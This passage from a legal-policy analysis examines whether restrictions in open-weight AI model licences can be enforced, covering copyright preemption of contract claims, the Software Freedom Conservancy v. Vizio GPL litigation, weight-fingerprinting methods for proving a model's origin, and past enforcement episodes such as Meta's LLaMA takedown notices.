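Section 301(a) of the Copyright Act displaces state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright's exclusive rights. Contract claims arise under state law, so the section can bar them. A court first asks whether the dispute concerns the kind of material copyright covers, and then whether the right claimed is equivalent to one of those exclusive rights. A claim survives if it has an "extra element" that makes it different in kind from an infringement claim.

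At the first step, courts often hold that material can fall within copyright's subject matter even though copyright does not protect it, as with an unoriginal list of telephone numbers. They reason that Congress meant such material to stay free for everyone to copy, and that states should not be able to restrict copying. So a developer could lose its copyright claim because nobody authored the weights, and copyright law could still block its contract claim. The developer could respond that weights are too unlike a literary work to fall within copyright's subject matter at all, so copyright law does not block the contract claim, but it would have to argue this while offering the weights to the public under a copyright licence.

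Courts disagree more openly about the second step. In *ProCD*, Judge Easterbrook reasoned that a copyright is a right against the world, while a contract generally affects only the parties, so the two are rarely equivalent. He enforced the licence even though he assumed that copyright did not protect the listings. This is the best precedent for a developer whose weights are not protected by copyright. Its weakness is that a standard licence attached to every copy of a model is meant to bind everyone who uses it, and the more users it binds, the more it resembles a right against the world.

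The New York appeals court was much less receptive to a contract claim in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022). Genius runs a website of transcribed song lyrics, which mostly belong to songwriters and music publishers. Its terms of use barred visitors from copying the lyrics commercially, and it accused Google of displaying its transcriptions in search results. The judges held that a promise not to copy the lyrics gave Genius the same right as a copyright would, so federal law preempted the claim. Their ruling was a summary order, which does not bind later courts, but the Supreme Court declined to review it in 2023. Like a model developer, Genius was trying to use contract terms to control material it had worked on but could not claim to own.

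In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal trial court in California dismissed X's claims on a different ground, conflict preemption. Bright Data collected and sold public posts from X, formerly Twitter, which X's terms forbade. The users owned the copyright in their posts, and X had only a non-exclusive licence. Judge William Alsup found that X was trying to create a private copyright system that would conflict with federal copyright law. An extra element does not prevent conflict preemption, because the judge asks whether enforcing the contract would frustrate the aims of federal law.

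This issue is less of an obstacle for European developers. *Ryanair v. PR Aviation* (2015), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerned the operator of a website that had copied flight data after accepting Ryanair's terms of use. EU law gives users of protected databases some rights that a contract cannot take away. The court held that these rights do not apply to a database protected by neither copyright nor the database right, so its owner could restrict use by contract, subject to national law. On that reasoning, if neither right protects model weights, a European developer could be freer to restrict their use, at least by people who had agreed to the terms.

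### How different kinds of terms would fare

Henderson and Lemley assess bans on competition, bans on commercial use and responsible-use terms separately. They expect bans on competition to be even harder to enforce than responsible-use terms, and they think recent rulings on preemption may weaken developers' state-law claims in general. They worry that contracts could create "quasi-copyright ownership where none should exist". They compare the developer to a dictionary publisher that forbids readers to use a word in ways it dislikes, even though it does not own the words it teaches.

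The comparison fits a ban on training rival models particularly well. A developer that imposes one is trying to keep competitors from using material that copyright may leave open to them, which is close to what Judge Alsup thought X was doing. Antitrust law gives a judge another reason to be suspicious of such a ban.

Whether a court would enforce a ban on commercial use is harder to predict. The court in *ProCD* enforced one, but another court refused to enforce Genius's ban on commercial copying. The result might depend on where the developer sued, and on whether the ban covered copying the weights for profit or running them for profit.

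The preemption argument is weakest against responsible-use terms. In *Altera v. Clear Logic* (2005), the Ninth Circuit let a contract claim proceed because it concerned how customers used the software's output, a kind of use that copyright doesn't reserve to the owner. A ban on using Llama to design a warhead restricts use in the same way. In *MDY*, Blizzard's copyright claim over bots failed because it lacked a link to an exclusive right. Here the lack of such a link would help the developer, because a promise about use is not equivalent to copyright. *Altera* binds federal trial courts in California, where Meta's licence requires disputes to be heard.

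A developer could also distinguish its position from X's, because banning weapons work does not reserve a market for Meta or stop anyone from copying public information. Judges would have more reason to object if Meta sued a researcher with a good fair use defence for breaching Llama's ban on removing safety measures. Henderson and Lemley see compelling reasons to leave many of these terms unenforceable, though they accept that this would give developers even fewer ways to stop misuse.

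*Altera* does not fully fit their ranking, however, because the court upheld a term that kept Altera's customers from helping a competitor. At least in the western states, a developer could also cite the case to defend a non-compete clause, although the developer would still have to deal with conflict preemption and antitrust law.

Terms about sharing the weights may be the most vulnerable to preemption. After the Federal Circuit sent Robert Jacobsen's model-train case back to the trial court, the judge held in 2009 that federal law preempted the accompanying contract claim, because the other side had promised little more than not to infringe copyright. If copyright covers BLOOM, BigScience can sue for infringement when somebody distributes the model without its restrictions. If copyright does not cover BLOOM, a contract claim over the same distribution could look like an attempt to get copyright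 protection through a contract. BigScience would answer that copyright law does not impose a duty to include the restrictions. It would need to win that argument, because it hopes to bind the next user by having the restrictions passed on.

### Software Freedom Conservancy v. Vizio

BigScience could find some support for this argument in a suit against the television maker Vizio. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a plaintiff in the largest BusyBox case, is trying to enforce the GPL without owning the copyright. Baker Botts' *When Consumers Enforce Open Source* (2026) recounts that the Conservancy bought a Vizio smart television in 2018 and found GPL software on it. The Conservancy asked for the source code, considered Vizio's responses inadequate and sued in a California state court in October 2021. According to its *Current Status of Vizio Case*, the complaint asks only for the code and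 not for money.

The Conservancy sued as a buyer of the television, claiming to be a third-party beneficiary of the GPL, which is an outsider who may enforce a contract because the parties meant to benefit them. The Software Freedom Conservancy (2021) said many lawyers had recommended contract law as a parallel route to the copyright claims it had used over BusyBox.

DLA Piper (2026) notes that copyright holders had brought all the earlier American cases about version 2 of the GPL. The one counterclaim by an outsider came from Ameriprise, a customer of the software company Versata. Versata had built a third company's GPL-licensed component into its product. When Versata sued Ameriprise over a separate licence, Ameriprise countered that Versata had broken the GPL by withholding source code. A federal judge in Texas held in 2014 that copyright law did not preempt this claim, because copyright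 imposes no duty to share source code.

#### The preemption rulings of 2022 and 2023

Vizio moved the case to federal court, arguing that the Conservancy was really making a copyright claim. In *Software Freedom Conservancy, Inc. v. Vizio, Inc. et al* (2022), Judge Josephine Staton of the US District Court for the Central District of California sent it back to state court that May. She followed the Texas decision and found an extra element in the claimed right to receive source code. Copyright lets owners stop others from copying and distributing their work, and she agreed with the Conservancy that a right to be given a copy appeared to be "the very opposite".

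Vizio pointed out that in the BusyBox litigation the Conservancy had treated the same failure to supply source code as copyright infringement. Judge Staton replied that plaintiffs may choose which claims to bring, and that the Conservancy could not have sued Vizio for infringement because it did not own the copyright. She also wrote that the duty to disclose source code was "best characterized as a covenant". If that were right, BusyBox's copyright holders could have sued over withheld source code only for breach of contract. But she was deciding which court should hear the case, and her remark doesn't bind judges in later infringement suits.

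The state court did not have to follow Judge Staton, so Vizio raised preemption again. It cited *Kabehie v. Zoland* (2002), in which a Californian appeals court said that Congress meant to preempt most contract claims of this kind. The Ninth Circuit had said in *Altera* that most courts allow them. In *Software Freedom Conservancy, Inc. vs. Vizio, Inc* (2023), Judge Sandy Leal of the Orange County Superior Court rejected Vizio's argument in December 2023, for much the same reasons as Judge Staton. By February 2024, Vizio (2024) had acknowledged in a court filing that the preemption defence was out of the case.

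These rulings help a developer less than they might appear to, because the Conservancy wants Vizio to hand over source code, and the judges stressed that copyright law offers no such remedy. A developer enforcing a use restriction wants a court to order someone to stop doing something, and copyright owners routinely ask for such orders. *Altera* is the closer precedent for that kind of claim.

#### Whether a buyer can enforce the GPL

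Vizio also argued that outsiders have no right to enforce the GPL. Under *Goonewardene v. ADP* (2019), the leading Californian case, an outsider must meet three requirements:

- The outsider would in fact benefit from the contract.
- Providing that benefit was a motivating purpose of the contracting parties.
- Letting the outsider sue would fit the contract's objectives and the parties' reasonable expectations.

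Vizio disputed only the last of these. It said that copyright holders could enforce the licence themselves, and warned that a ruling for the Conservancy could lead to tens of thousands of lawsuits. Judge Leal was sympathetic to the Conservancy. She observed that copyright holders would bear all the costs of enforcing the source-code duty and get no real benefit, and that recipients could be sure of getting the code only if they could sue for it. The licence refers to supplying the code to "any third party".

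However, the Orange County Superior Court held only that there was a factual dispute for a trial to resolve. The Software Freedom Conservancy's *Judge dismisses Vizio's call for summary judgment* (2024) describes the order as echoing its argument that consumers can enforce the GPL, but the judge had not decided that issue. In March 2024 she granted part of the Conservancy's own motion and again left its status as a beneficiary undecided (Orange County Superior Court, 2024). There was evidence that the Free Software Foundation, which wrote the GPL, had not meant outsiders to enforce it, although the Foundation's executive director later testified that they should be able to.

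#### The rulings of December 2025 and February 2026

The Conservancy then argued more simply that Vizio had made it a direct promise. A menu on the television offered source code on request for a processing fee, and in April 2023 the Conservancy's systems administrator had asked Vizio for the code in an online chat. In a provisional ruling in early December 2025, the Orange County Superior Court accepted this argument but refused to decide the third-party claim. The Software Freedom Conservancy welcomed the result in *Judge Issues Tentative Ruling in Favor of SFC* (2025) and noted that such rulings are not final.

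Later that month Vizio won on a separate point. In the Orange County Superior Court's *Software Freedom Conservancy, Inc. vs. Vizio, Inc* (2025), Judge Leal held that version 2 of the GPL does not require a manufacturer to let customers reinstall modified software on a television and keep the television working properly. The licence does require manufacturers to supply "the scripts used to control compilation and installation", but she read this as helping people reuse the code elsewhere. She reasoned that the drafters could have written a broader requirement if they had wanted one. The Software Freedom Conservancy called the ruling irrelevant, saying it had never claimed that devices must keep working after modification.

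Judge Leal refused to add a duty that the licence text did not spell out, even though the Conservancy offered evidence of how people in the free software community understood the text. An AI developer could expect similar treatment if it argued that a general commitment to responsible AI implied a ban on a use its licence did not list.

The trial was due to start on 12 January 2026 but was delayed because an older case needed more time in the same court (Kühn, 2026, *Some Unfortunate Delays in our Struggle for Copyleft Justice*). On 17 February, Judge Leal issued her final decision on the Conservancy's motion. According to Baker Botts, she found factual disputes on both arguments, so the direct promise went to trial along with the third-party claim. She had provisionally favoured the Conservancy on one point, but she left it undecided because the parties disputed who had asked for the code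 and when.

PPC Land (2026) reported that a jury would begin hearing the Vizio case on 10 August 2026. No verdict is publicly known, and *Harald Welte wins European SFS Award* (Rijo, 2026) still described the dispute as a current lawsuit on 13 November. American courts have allowed a GPL contract claim by someone who owns no copyright to survive a preemption challenge, but no ruling in the Vizio case establishes that a buyer may enforce the licence.

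### Who could be a beneficiary of a use restriction

If the Conservancy wins, people other than developers might try to enforce the restrictions on models. For example, someone whose former partner used BLOOM to write abusive messages might sue under the license's ban on harassing others. The victim would have benefited if the user had kept that promise, which meets the first requirement in *Goonewardene*.

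The second is harder. BigScience restricted some uses on ethical grounds, so protecting people from abuse was arguably one of its purposes. But the test refers to the purposes of both contracting parties, and the former partner presumably just wanted a language model. The GPL is much clearer about outsiders because it requires distributors to offer them something specific. BLOOM's licence prohibits certain uses but promises nothing to people who might be harmed.

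The last requirement could go either way. In *Goonewardene*, the California Supreme Court refused to let an employee sue the payroll company her employer had hired, partly because the employer could sue for itself. BigScience could also sue for itself, but Judge Leal's point about incentives applies to it at least as strongly as to the GPL's copyright holders. A research collaboration that gives its model away would spend a great deal on suing a stalker and gain almost nothing. A judge would still have to consider how many claims might follow if everyone a model had disparaged could enforce the licence. A ban on weapons work is presumably intended to benefit the general public, and courts are unlikely to let any member of the public sue.

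A developer might itself need to rely on third-party rights. Suppose a start-up fine-tunes BLOOM and releases its own version (a fork) under an agreement that repeats all 13 of BLOOM's restrictions, and a user of the fork then breaks one. BigScience never dealt with the user, whose agreement is with the start-up, which may have gone out of business or may not care.

Kyle Mitchell pointed out that BLOOM's licence does not specify who must be able to enforce the restrictions in the start-up's agreement. BigScience could claim to be an intended beneficiary of that agreement, since it wrote the restrictions and required their inclusion. The start-up could reply that it included them only to comply with the BLOOM licence, not to benefit BigScience. Many commercial contracts also contain a standard clause that bars outsiders from enforcing them. If the start-up's agreement included one, BigScience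 would probably have no contract claim against the user, and it would be unclear whether adding the clause broke the BLOOM licence.

A better-drafted licence could largely avoid this problem. It could require every later agreement to name the original developer as entitled to enforce the restrictions. It could also give a defined group, such as people harassed by a user, the right to sue. A developer might hesitate over the second option, because those people could then argue that the developer had obligations to them too.

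### Trade secrets and federal statutes

Trade secret law protects valuable information that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. A company could use it against an employee who stole unreleased weights. Once the company publishes the weights for anyone to download, they are no longer secret, even if the licence restricts their use.

Henderson and Lemley expect two federal statutes to offer only limited help. One is the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). Blizzard won a partial victory under its ban on bypassing technical locks, but downloaded weights normally have no lock to bypass. The DMCA also prohibits removing copyright information from a work. This could cover a mirror that deletes the licence file, but only if the person who removed it knew, or had reason to know, that this would help someone infringe copyright. The developer would therefore still have to prove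 that it owned a copyright, as Meta would if someone contested the takedown notices it has sent over Llama.

The other statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation. Someone running Llama on their own machine isn't accessing Meta's computers. The Supreme Court also read the statute narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A Georgia police sergeant had searched a licence-plate database in return for money, although his department allowed searches only for police work. The Court held that he had not violated the statute, because he was entitled to use the database, even though his purpose was forbidden. A developer complaining that someone used a model for a forbidden purpose would face the same objection, even if the model ran on the developer's own servers.

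## How would a violation be found and proved?

A licensor has to prove what the defendant did, whether it sues for infringement or breach of contract. BusyBox's developers could get most of that proof by buying the defendant's product. The developer of an open-weight model may be able to prove that a company has the model without knowing how the company uses it.

### How engineers found BusyBox

Many violations came to light because a customer was curious. *The Anatomy of a Modern GPL Violation* (Kühn, 2009) describes how a programmer buys a new device, looks inside it, recognises BusyBox and emails Kühn. After ten years of enforcement work, Kühn rated a company's odds of getting away with a violation as "incredibly low". The one exception he allowed was a company with about five customers, none of whom asks for the source code.

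The inspection needed little equipment. A router's software comes as firmware, a file that contains the Linux kernel and other programs in compressed form. *FOSS compliance engineering in the embedded industry* (Coughlan and Hemel, 2009) explains that an engineer searches this file for the byte patterns that mark the start of each compressed part, then extracts and unpacks the parts, often within a few minutes. The engineer then extracts any readable text. Compilers leave text such as error messages intact, so a device that contains BusyBox also contains phrases from its source code. Some makers encrypt their firmware, but most devices have a serial port on the circuit board that gives the engineer another way to access the software.

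*Finding Software License Violations Through Binary Code Clone Detection* (Hemel, Kalleberg and colleagues, 2011) describes a tool that automates the search. An early version looked for the text "BusyBox v", which comes just before the version number. A later version compared a file's text with 42 million strings from the source code of free programs. On ten programs whose contents the team knew, it found 83% of the components, and 85% of the components it reported were present. It raised more false alarms on commercial files, but it listed the matching text, so an engineer could quickly check each result. OSADL, an open source industry group that uses the tool in its licence audits, reports that the tool often finds hundreds or thousands of matches, which makes reuse "virtually impossible to deny".

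The GPL lets anyone ship BusyBox, so finding it did not prove a violation. The engineer also had to check the box, the manual and the device's menus for the source code or a written offer to supply it. Many people reported companies merely for not putting the source on a website, which Coughlan and Hemel list among the most common false alarms, since a written offer is enough. If a company supplied source code, someone had to check that it matched the firmware, which took much longer than the unpacking.

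The Software Freedom Law Center confirmed the violations itself before it filed the 2009 suit. In its earlier suit against Monsoon, it pointed out that the company had acknowledged on its own website that its firmware contained BusyBox, which made the violation easier to confirm. The plaintiffs did not need evidence from inside a company, because the device proved that the company had distributed BusyBox, and the lack of source code or an offer to provide it proved the breach.

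### Whose model is it?

A model's licensor has to prove both whose weights the defendant has and what the defendant uses them for. Many companies name the model they use, as Llama's licence requires. If a company denies using the licensor's model, the licensor needs a technical test to identify the weights.

An exact copy of a model is easy to recognise because its weights are identical to the original's. But people often modify a model before using it, for example by fine-tuning it, quantising it (storing each number less precisely to save memory) or merging its weights with those of other models. Researchers have therefore developed fingerprinting methods to detect traces of the original that survive such changes.

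#### Comparing two sets of weights

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, ask how likely it is that two models would look so similar if their developers had trained them separately. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of units, and each unit has its own row of weights. Training starts from random numbers, so chance decides which unit ends up doing which job. The twelfth unit in one model has no reason to resemble the twelfth unit in another, unless one model descends from the other or both have a common ancestor. The test has four steps:

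1. Take the same layer from both models and measure how similar each unit in one is to every unit in the other.
2. Pair the units off, one to one, so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
3. Check whether the paired units sit in the same positions, using the formula r = 1 − 6Σd² / (h(h² − 1)). Here h is the number of units and d is the difference in position within each pair. If every unit pairs with its exact counterpart, r is 1. For unrelated models it is close to 0.
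4. Convert r into a p-value, the probability that unrelated models would match at least this well by chance, and combine the p-values from all the layers.

The team tried the test on 21 models with the same design as Llama's 7-billion-parameter version, which gave 210 pairs, and it correctly identified all 69 related pairs. In the examples the paper lists, the p-values for related models were too small for the computer to store. The test still worked on a descendant of Llama 2 whose developers had trained it on another 750 billion tokens (word fragments), more than a third of the amount Meta had used for the original. It also showed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, derives from Llama 2.

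A court would also want to know how often the test wrongly links unrelated models. Zhu and colleagues trained two models on the same data with the same method, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data, and the test did not identify them as related. They also prove that the test's false positive rate is correct whatever the suspect model's developer did, provided the licensor trained its own model in an ordinary way. A licensor could therefore rely on a match without trusting the defendant's account of how it trained its model.

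This version works only on models of the same design and assumes that nobody has tried to disguise the copy. The team built a second version for models that don't meet these conditions. It has no such proof, but tests on 141 unrelated pairs of models showed no sign of excess false alarms. It can also trace individual layers, and it identified which layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model Meta had used to make a smaller one.

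Neither version is meant to detect distillation, because the new model has its own random starting point. BigScience would need other evidence to enforce BLOOM's terms on distilled models.

#### How accurate the methods are

*SoK* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, compared eight fingerprinting methods on a benchmark called LeaFBench. It tested each of 13 source models from well-known families against 149 models, some derived from the source and some not, for a total of 1,937 pairs. Four of the methods need the suspect model's weights, while the other four only send questions to an API and study the answers.

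The table reports AUC, the probability that a method gives a randomly chosen related pair a higher score than a randomly chosen unrelated pair. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect method 1.

| Method | Needs | AUC | Related pairs found at 1% false positives | AUC after fine-tuning | AUC after quantisation | AUC after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDF | Weights | 0.995 | 99.2% | 0.981 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
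| HuRef | Weights | 0.994 | 94.3% | 0.984 | 1.000 | 0.985 |
| REEF | Weights | 0.896 | 63.4% | 0.843 | 0.851 | 0.936 |
| Gradient | Weights | 0.798 | 37.4% | 0.731 | 0.749 | 0.818 |
| TRAP | API | 0.712 | 22.7% | 0.619 | 0.743 | 0.670 |
| MET | API | 0.654 | 35.6% | 0.505 | 0.589 | 0.568 |
| LLMmap | API | 0.632 | 25.3% | 0.535 | 0.551 | 0.579 |
| SEF | API | 0.581 | 28.2% | 0.542 | 0.534 | 0.578 |

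PDF and HuRef, which compare weights directly, identify related models almost perfectly, even after the usual modifications. REEF and Gradient also need the weights, but they compare how models respond to a set of inputs, and they do worse. *SELF* (2025) reports that its newer weight-based method found 97.9% of related pairs at the same false positive rate on 65 of these models. Its main failure was a model that had merged in only a little of TinyLlama, a small open model, and the rival methods missed that one too. How much of a model someone must take before the licence applies is also a legal question, which fingerprinting cannot settle.

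#### When the licensor can only query an API

If a company only sells access to its model, the licensor can do no more than send that model questions and compare its answers with those of the licensor's own model.

*SetPrint* (2026) shows how such a test works. The tester takes four short programming questions and makes four more versions of each by swapping neighbouring letters in five of the words. The licensor's model and the suspect model each answer all 20 questions ten times, giving 200 answers per model. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculates how much each set of typing errors changed the answers. The tester compares the 16 changes from one model with the 16 from the other, on the theory that the same errors change related models' answers in similar ways.

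The API-only methods in the table would be poor evidence in court. MET did barely better than chance on fine-tuned models. Suppose Meta used it to screen 1,000 chat services, of which 50 ran on Llama, and accepted a false positive rate of 1%. It would catch about 18 of the 50 and wrongly flag about 10 of the others, so roughly one accusation in three would be false. That might be good enough for deciding where to look next. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues) also criticises methods that use random or hand-written questions for failing once someone has modified the model.

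A developer can prepare for this problem by planting a fingerprint before release. The developer adjusts the weights so that the model gives a particular odd answer to a secret question, and later asks any service it suspects that question. Rural Telephone, which lost the *Feist* case, had similarly included four invented listings in its directory, and they turned up in its rival's.

Planted fingerprints often survive modification. In *FPEdit* (2025), the secret answer came back almost every time after quantisation. Most models in *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) kept their fingerprints after fine-tuning on general instructions or medical conversations. *CTCC* (2025) reports good results overall, but the success rate fell to about 41% in one case, a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on general instructions. As *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) stresses, unrelated models must also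 almost never give the secret answer. Otherwise, a match would prove little. The method's main drawback is that it can't help with a model that is already public.

Shao and colleagues leave open how a licensor would come to suspect a particular model, though they mention hints such as similar performance or the same number of parameters. Router makers had thousands of customers who could examine the routers, but a company that uses a model only in-house has no customers who could examine it.

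### What is the model being used for?

Running a model does not change its weights. A copy of Llama 4 used for a year to help select military targets is identical to one used to summarise recipes. An expert who examined the file could prove that it came from Meta, but not how it had been used. Records of the prompts and outputs would show that, but they are on the user's own servers, if the user kept them at all.

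Fine-tuning can leave some evidence. If a firm trained BLOOM further on police files, the altered weights might reveal the intended use, and the training files certainly would, but firms usually keep both private.

Some banned uses do become visible:

- **Products.** A company that sells medical advice from a chatbot has to advertise it, and a firm that sells crime predictions to police forces will often appear in public contracts. The licensor still has to show which model is behind the product.
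- **Modified models.** Someone who removes Llama's safety measures and uploads the result has published the evidence, often with a description of what they did.
- **Research papers.** Researchers usually name the model they used and explain what they used it for.
- **Messages and posts.** A victim of harassment has the abusive text, but a few sentences rarely reveal which model wrote them, or whether a model wrote them at all.

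A licensor relying on public evidence would therefore find a clinic whose chatbot gives overconfident answers long before it found a secret weapons programme. People who run disinformation campaigns or write malware also try to hide what they are doing, so the uses that worry policymakers most are probably the hardest for a licensor to discover.

McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, who are among the licences' leading supporters, write in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses* (2025) that tools for tracking whether people obey the restrictions are "severely lacking". Code scanners can show that a program uses a restricted model, but they are worse at showing how the program uses it. The paper proposes better channels for the public to report violations, and suggests that fingerprints and watermarks (hidden patterns in a model's output) could help trace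 them. It also warns that without such tools, people may grow cynical about the licences and violate them more often. Large companies might be able to track their models, but the academics and small organisations that use these licences would struggle.

A public reporting channel would work much as Kühn's inbox did, but it depends on somebody seeing the violation. If the use is secret, the witness would usually be an employee, who would risk their career by reporting a licence breach.

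#### How many models carry use restrictions

McDuff and colleagues also analysed licensing across 1,704,180 models on Hugging Face and found that almost 650,000 had a licence. Of those, 12.1%, or nearly 80,000, had a use-restriction licence, and 61.5% had an open source one. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) put the restricted share at 19.0% in April 2025, presumably because they sorted the licences differently. Most of the models in each count are probably fine-tuned versions of better-known ones.

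The restrictions look more important if we count downloads instead of models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that licences with acceptable use policies were gaining download share from licences that allow any use. All three counts predate Google's and Meta's 2026 decisions to release new models under Apache 2.0.

No licensor could monitor tens of thousands of models by hand, and few would want to. Someone who fine-tuned a small model as a hobby has little reason to investigate its users.

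### Licence terms that disappear along the way

A licensor also has to show that the defendant received the terms, at least if it sues for breach of contract. Jewitt and colleagues checked whether model licences reach the applications built on them. They searched the software site GitHub for programs that mentioned any of 9,112 popular models, then analysed the code to confirm that each program loaded the model, which left 136,375 repositories (project folders). Where a model had a licence written specially for machine learning, the category that includes use restrictions, only 0.4% of the repositories kept its terms. Nearly all the others had a permissive licence.

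The audit is better evidence that application developers ignore model licence terms than that they break them. The team counts 35.5% of the links between models and applications as licence violations, but that figure depends heavily on the team's own rules about which licences are compatible. Under the European Commission's compatibility rules, which were not designed for model licences, the rate is 3.2%. A programmer who puts an MIT licence on an application may also mean it to cover only the application's code, while the program downloads the model separately under the model's own licence.

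*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), a later audit by much the same group, looked for the licence documents themselves. It traced 124,278 chains from a dataset to a model trained on it and then to an application. In chains where all three were labelled with a permissive licence (MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD), the full licence text was missing from 95.8% of the 4,077 models and 96.5% of the 1,015 datasets, but 91.9% of the applications included it. The best-known organisations did no better, as only 7 of their 462 models and datasets had both the licence text and a copyright notice.

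The team then took the few models with complete paperwork and looked for their copyright notices in the applications that used them. Only 121 of 2,104 links, or 5.75%, preserved the notice. The rest aren't necessarily infringements, because an application that doesn't include a copy of the model may not have to include its notice. The researchers say they are measuring legal risk, not deciding who broke the law.

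Neither finding covers use-restriction licences directly. But keeping a notice is about the easiest duty a licence can impose, and BLOOM's licence imposes a much heavier one by requiring distributors to bind the next user to its restrictions. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), which examined 1.86 million models, also found that licences tend to shift from restrictive to permissive or copyleft terms as people adapt a model. A company that downloads the third or fourth version may see only an "MIT" label and could truthfully say that it never agreed to any restriction.

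### Before filing, and after

A lawyer who signs a complaint in US federal court certifies that evidence supports its factual claims, or probably will after further investigation. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court also required the facts alleged in a complaint to make the claim plausible. The Software Freedom Law Center could meet both requirements by showing that a television's software contained text strings from BusyBox and that the company selling it had not answered a letter about the violation.

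Someone suing over a use restriction would need evidence on several points:

- The defendant has the model. A public statement would do, or a test on the weights if they are available. A match through an API would probably need support from something else.
- The defendant accepted the licence, if the claim is for breach of contract. Meta may have a record of this from its download page.
- The defendant used the model for a banned purpose. An advertisement, a public contract, a research paper or an insider's account could show this.

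If the case survived the early motions, the plaintiff could use discovery, the stage at which each side can make the other hand over documents and answer questions under oath. It could ask for the defendant's weights, though a judge worried about trade secrets might let only an independent expert see them. The expert would not need long, since PDF and HuRef each took less than a minute on two graphics cards when Shao and colleagues tested them on four models.

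Discovery could also reveal how the defendant used the model. The plaintiff could request logs of prompts and responses, fine-tuning data, customer contracts and internal emails, and could question the engineers who built the system. A few emails about a targeting project would be stronger evidence of that use than a model fingerprint.

However, a defendant cannot hand over logs it never kept, and its duty to preserve any logs it has generally begins only when it can foresee a lawsuit. A warning letter would usually trigger that duty, but might also prompt a dishonest company to destroy the evidence. If the use was military, the government could try to keep the records out of court as state secrets.

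The larger difficulty is that a plaintiff normally gets discovery only after filing a plausible complaint, and when the use is secret, it needs discovery to learn the facts that would make the complaint plausible. In France, a judge can authorise copyright owners to have evidence seized before they sue. That helps only if copyright covers the weights, and the owner must still give the judge some reason to suspect the company.

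## What have model developers done when their licences were broken?

Developers of open-weight models have seldom done more than send a letter or make a public statement when someone broke their licence. Henderson and Lemley wrote in 2025 that no model developer had sought damages or an injunction under its terms of use. The only enforcement they found was the suspension of some accounts, which does not stop anyone who has already downloaded the weights from using them. No later suit has become well known in the English-language press, though arbitration is usually confidential and a case in a Chinese or European court could easily go unreported there. The Beijing court that ruled for Douyin in 2025 dealt with a copied model, but under unfair competition law rather than a public licence.

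Most known breaches of model-weight licences never reached a court. By comparison, BusyBox's developers and their allies sued 21 companies in a little over two years.

| Episode | Term at issue | Developer's response | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA leak, 2023 | Limit on who could have the weights | Takedown notice | GitHub removed the material, then restored it |
| Sexual images made with Stable Diffusion | Ban on harassing others | No suit | A city government sued website operators |
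| Chinese military researchers' use of Llama, 2024 | Ban on military use | Public statement | No known change by the researchers |
| Kimi K2.5 in Cursor's Composer 2, 2026 | Duty to display the model's name | Public congratulations | Cursor admitted the omission |
| DeepSeek V3 in Rakuten AI 3.0, 2026 | Duty to keep the copyright notice | None known | Rakuten reportedly added a notice |

### Meta's takedown notice over LLaMA

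In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to researchers it had approved. Within days the full model was online. US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal later complained to Mark Zuckerberg that it had become "available to anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight" (Hawley's office, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023).

Meta responded with takedown notices, which let a copyright owner act without going to court. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a website that hosts users' files can avoid liability for their infringements if it promptly removes material after a copyright owner complains. The user who posted the material can send a counter-notice stating that the removal was a mistake. GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Takedown Notice* explains that the site then restores the material within 10 to 14 days, unless the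 owner reports that it has started legal action against the user.

Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), dated 20 March, concerned llama-dl, a GitHub repository for quickly downloading LLaMA's weights. OpSec Online, a contractor acting for Meta, wrote the notice in general terms that would suit a pirated film, referring to "streaming" and to permission to "exhibit" the work. The notice identified LLaMA by a link to a blog post and did not explain why copyright would cover model weights. It alleged that most of other users' copies of the repository also infringed, so GitHub applied the notice to all 403 repositories in the network.

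The takedown had a quicker and wider effect than any BusyBox suit, but the effect did not last. The user behind llama-dl sent a counter-notice arguing that the material did not qualify for copyright protection, and GitHub restored the repository. Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*, summarising a Business Insider report, found no sign that Meta had pursued the matter further.

Meta was in a better position to sue at that point than most licensors are. Its complaint was about distributing copies, which copyright reserves to the owner, so it would not have had to argue that copyright also covers a forbidden use. It also had an identifiable defendant, because a valid counter-notice must include the user's name and address and consent to be sued in a federal court. But to keep the material offline, Meta would have had to sue within about two weeks. Unless it had already registered a copyright in LLaMA,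 it would also have needed the Copyright Office to act on an application in that time. It would then have had to convince a judge that somebody at Meta was the author of the weights.

Meta may have decided that a suit was pointless. The weights were already circulating elsewhere, and winning against one user would not have removed the other copies. That July it released Llama 2 to the public under a licence that allowed most commercial use, so it had little reason to pursue copies of the older model.

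Takedown notices could still help a developer in narrower cases. If somebody uploads a Llama model with its safety measures removed, or a copy without its licence file, a notice might get it taken off a popular site permanently, since many users will not bother to send a counter-notice. However, the procedure covers only copyright claims, so a developer that doubts its copyright and plans to rely on contract law has no right to use it. GitHub warns people who send notices that facts, "including data", are generally not copyrightable. A notice also has no effect on a company that runs the model privately, because there is no host to send it to.

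### Chinese military researchers and Llama

Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers had built a military chatbot, ChatBIT, on an early Llama model with 13 billion parameters. Some of the researchers worked at the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of the People's Liberation Army. The team had trained the model further to answer questions on military subjects, to help gather intelligence and support operational decisions, and had described it in a paper published that June. Reuters could not establish whether the army had put ChatBIT into service.

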